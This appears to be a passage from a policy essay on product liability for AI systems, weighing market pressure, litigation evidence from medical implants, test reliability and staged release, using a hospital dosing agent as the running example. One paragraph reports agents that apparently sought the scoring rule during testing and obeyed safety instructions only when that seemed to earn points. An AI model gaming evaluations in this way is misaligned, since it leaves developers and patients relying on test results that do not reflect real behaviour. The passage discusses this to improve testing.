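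Goldberg and Zipursky also object that markets, regulators and courts do not work separately. A lawsuit can uncover the danger that customers and regulators then react to, so removing liability might also weaken the pressure from markets and regulators. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge this effect but give it less weight. They stand by their conclusion in their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*.

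The statistical evidence suggests that a large increase in lawsuits need not produce a large increase in safety. It doesn't help a court choose a legal category, because Polinsky and Shavell question nearly all liability to customers, including ordinary negligence. They say that the same method would work for services such as medicine, and that their logic doesn't depend on whether the customer buys a product or a service.

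The argument that market pressure reduces the need for product liability fits AI only in part. It assumes a product that is widely sold and widely publicized, like a famous chatbot. A dosing system used in 40 hospitals is neither, and the argument's proponents accept that liability is more useful for products with smaller markets. The case for liability is stronger still when the victims are strangers to the company, like the owners of a hacked server, because they cannot punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere.

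Market pressure also works only if buyers know the risk. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a gadget costs $10 to make and does $1 of harm on average, so its true cost is $11. A buyer who thinks the harm is 75 cents and values the gadget at $10.85 will buy it and lose 15 cents. Making the seller liable raises the price to $11 and prevents the mistake. Buyers of AI systems may easily misjudge risks too, because many are new to the technology and its errors differ from those of the people it replaces. Opacity makes the mistake more likely unless someone publishes reliable failure rates.

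Liability meant to make companies test more can also make them leave a market. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines what happened after Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Vitek's patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had much more money. Suppliers then became reluctant to sell materials to any implant maker. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, excluding the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices.

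American implant makers also lost ground relative to foreign ones, which had better access to other suppliers, so a general fall in demand for implants does not explain the result. DuPont's own patenting did not fall, because implants were a tiny part of its business. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they played no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

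A company that supplies a general-purpose AI model to thousands of businesses may, like DuPont, refuse to serve a market where its expected liability exceeds its profit. If hospitals bring it $1 million of profit and $2.5 million of expected liability, spending $3 million on a test would not make serving them profitable. The comparison is weaker on control, because DuPont told implant makers that testing was their job, while a model developer determines much of how the finished system behaves. Exempting the developer from liability, as Congress exempted the implant makers' suppliers, could therefore reduce the incentive to test for the party best able to find the fault.

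Galasso and Luo's 2024 study covers lawsuits against the makers of the devices themselves, following 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020. Major groups of lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. While one was active, the companies sued were about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to introduce a new product in the category under litigation. Competitors in that category also slowed down, though by less. The decline did not spread to other categories, patenting did not fall, and new products returned soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

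For AI policy, this result is more encouraging than that of the implant study, because it links litigation to safer products as well as delay. But neither study measured how much companies tested their products. A company might have produced safer devices by testing more, copying a competitor or dropping its riskiest ideas. Galasso and Luo also describe two earlier studies, one of them their own, in which greater liability was associated with more research spending or patenting. Overall, the evidence supports a moderate version of the model, in which companies respond to liability, but their response depends heavily on who bears it and what other options companies have.

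### How well tests predict an agent's behaviour

In the model, the test always finds the fault. Real tests miss things, and a test that misses more is worth less to the developer. If *q* is the chance that the test finds the fault, and the costs are the same as before, the developer tests only if

s > (2 + q) / (10 × q).

With a perfect test, the developer will test only if it has to pay for more than 30% of the harm, as before. That threshold rises to 50% if the test finds the fault half of the time, and to 90% if it finds the fault a quarter of the time. If the test finds the fault less than about 22% of the time, the developer won't test even if it pays for all the harm, and the test isn't worth its cost to society either.

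The original dosing system is fairly easy to test on old cases, but greater autonomy makes this harder. An agent that also orders blood tests, messages doctors and changes later doses affects what happens next, and the old records do not show how the patient or the doctor would have responded. The developer has to build a simulated hospital, and any inaccuracies in the simulation make the test less reliable.

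An agent also has more chances to make a serious mistake on a longer task. If it makes one in every 1,000 steps on average, and the mistakes are independent, it will complete a 50-step task without a serious mistake about 95% of the time, and a 1,000-step task about 37% of the time. Good results on short tasks are therefore a poor guide to how an agent will perform over a week. Ruling out a disaster that happens once in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 runs without one, all under conditions that resemble actual use.

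An agent may also behave differently because it is being tested. One that looks for the scoring rule, as OpenAI's agents seemed to do in the Hugging Face attack, might follow a safety instruction when doing so appears to earn a point and ignore it on a hospital ward. One incident can't show how common this is, but it gives developers a reason to use tests that an agent can't easily recognise as tests and to compare the results with logs from real use.

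Testing an autonomous agent can also cause harm, as it did in that attack. A rule that covers only products on the market would encourage developers to test before release but give them no reason to contain the tests properly. Fault liability would give them a reason, as would a rule that held developers responsible for their agents' acts at any stage.

One argument for strict liability over fault liability is stronger when tests are poor. Under fault liability, a court has to decide which tests a careful developer would have run, which may be unknown for new kinds of agent. The developer can satisfy the court with familiar tests and neglect the ones that only its own engineers would think of. A strictly liable developer saves money whenever it prevents harm, even if a judge would not have thought of the method. If no test works well, though, strict liability is more likely to raise the agent's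 price, narrow its permitted uses or keep it off the market than to improve testing.

A gradual release may then be more useful than another laboratory test. Suppose the developer first supplies four of the 40 hospitals, so that a fault causes $1 million of harm instead of $10 million before anyone notices it. The delay costs the developer $2 million in lost profit and the repair costs $1 million, so it will release the system gradually only if it would bear more than a third of the $9 million in harm avoided. In the model, it would do so under full strict liability or the 70% presumption, but not under the fault or agent-like rules. Gradual release also depends on noticing the fault in time, which is difficult with a blood thinner because some patients bleed even on the correct dose. The first four hospitals would need to compare their haemorrhage rates with those of similar hospitals and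 investigate every unusual dose, because their patients would in effect be taking part in the test.
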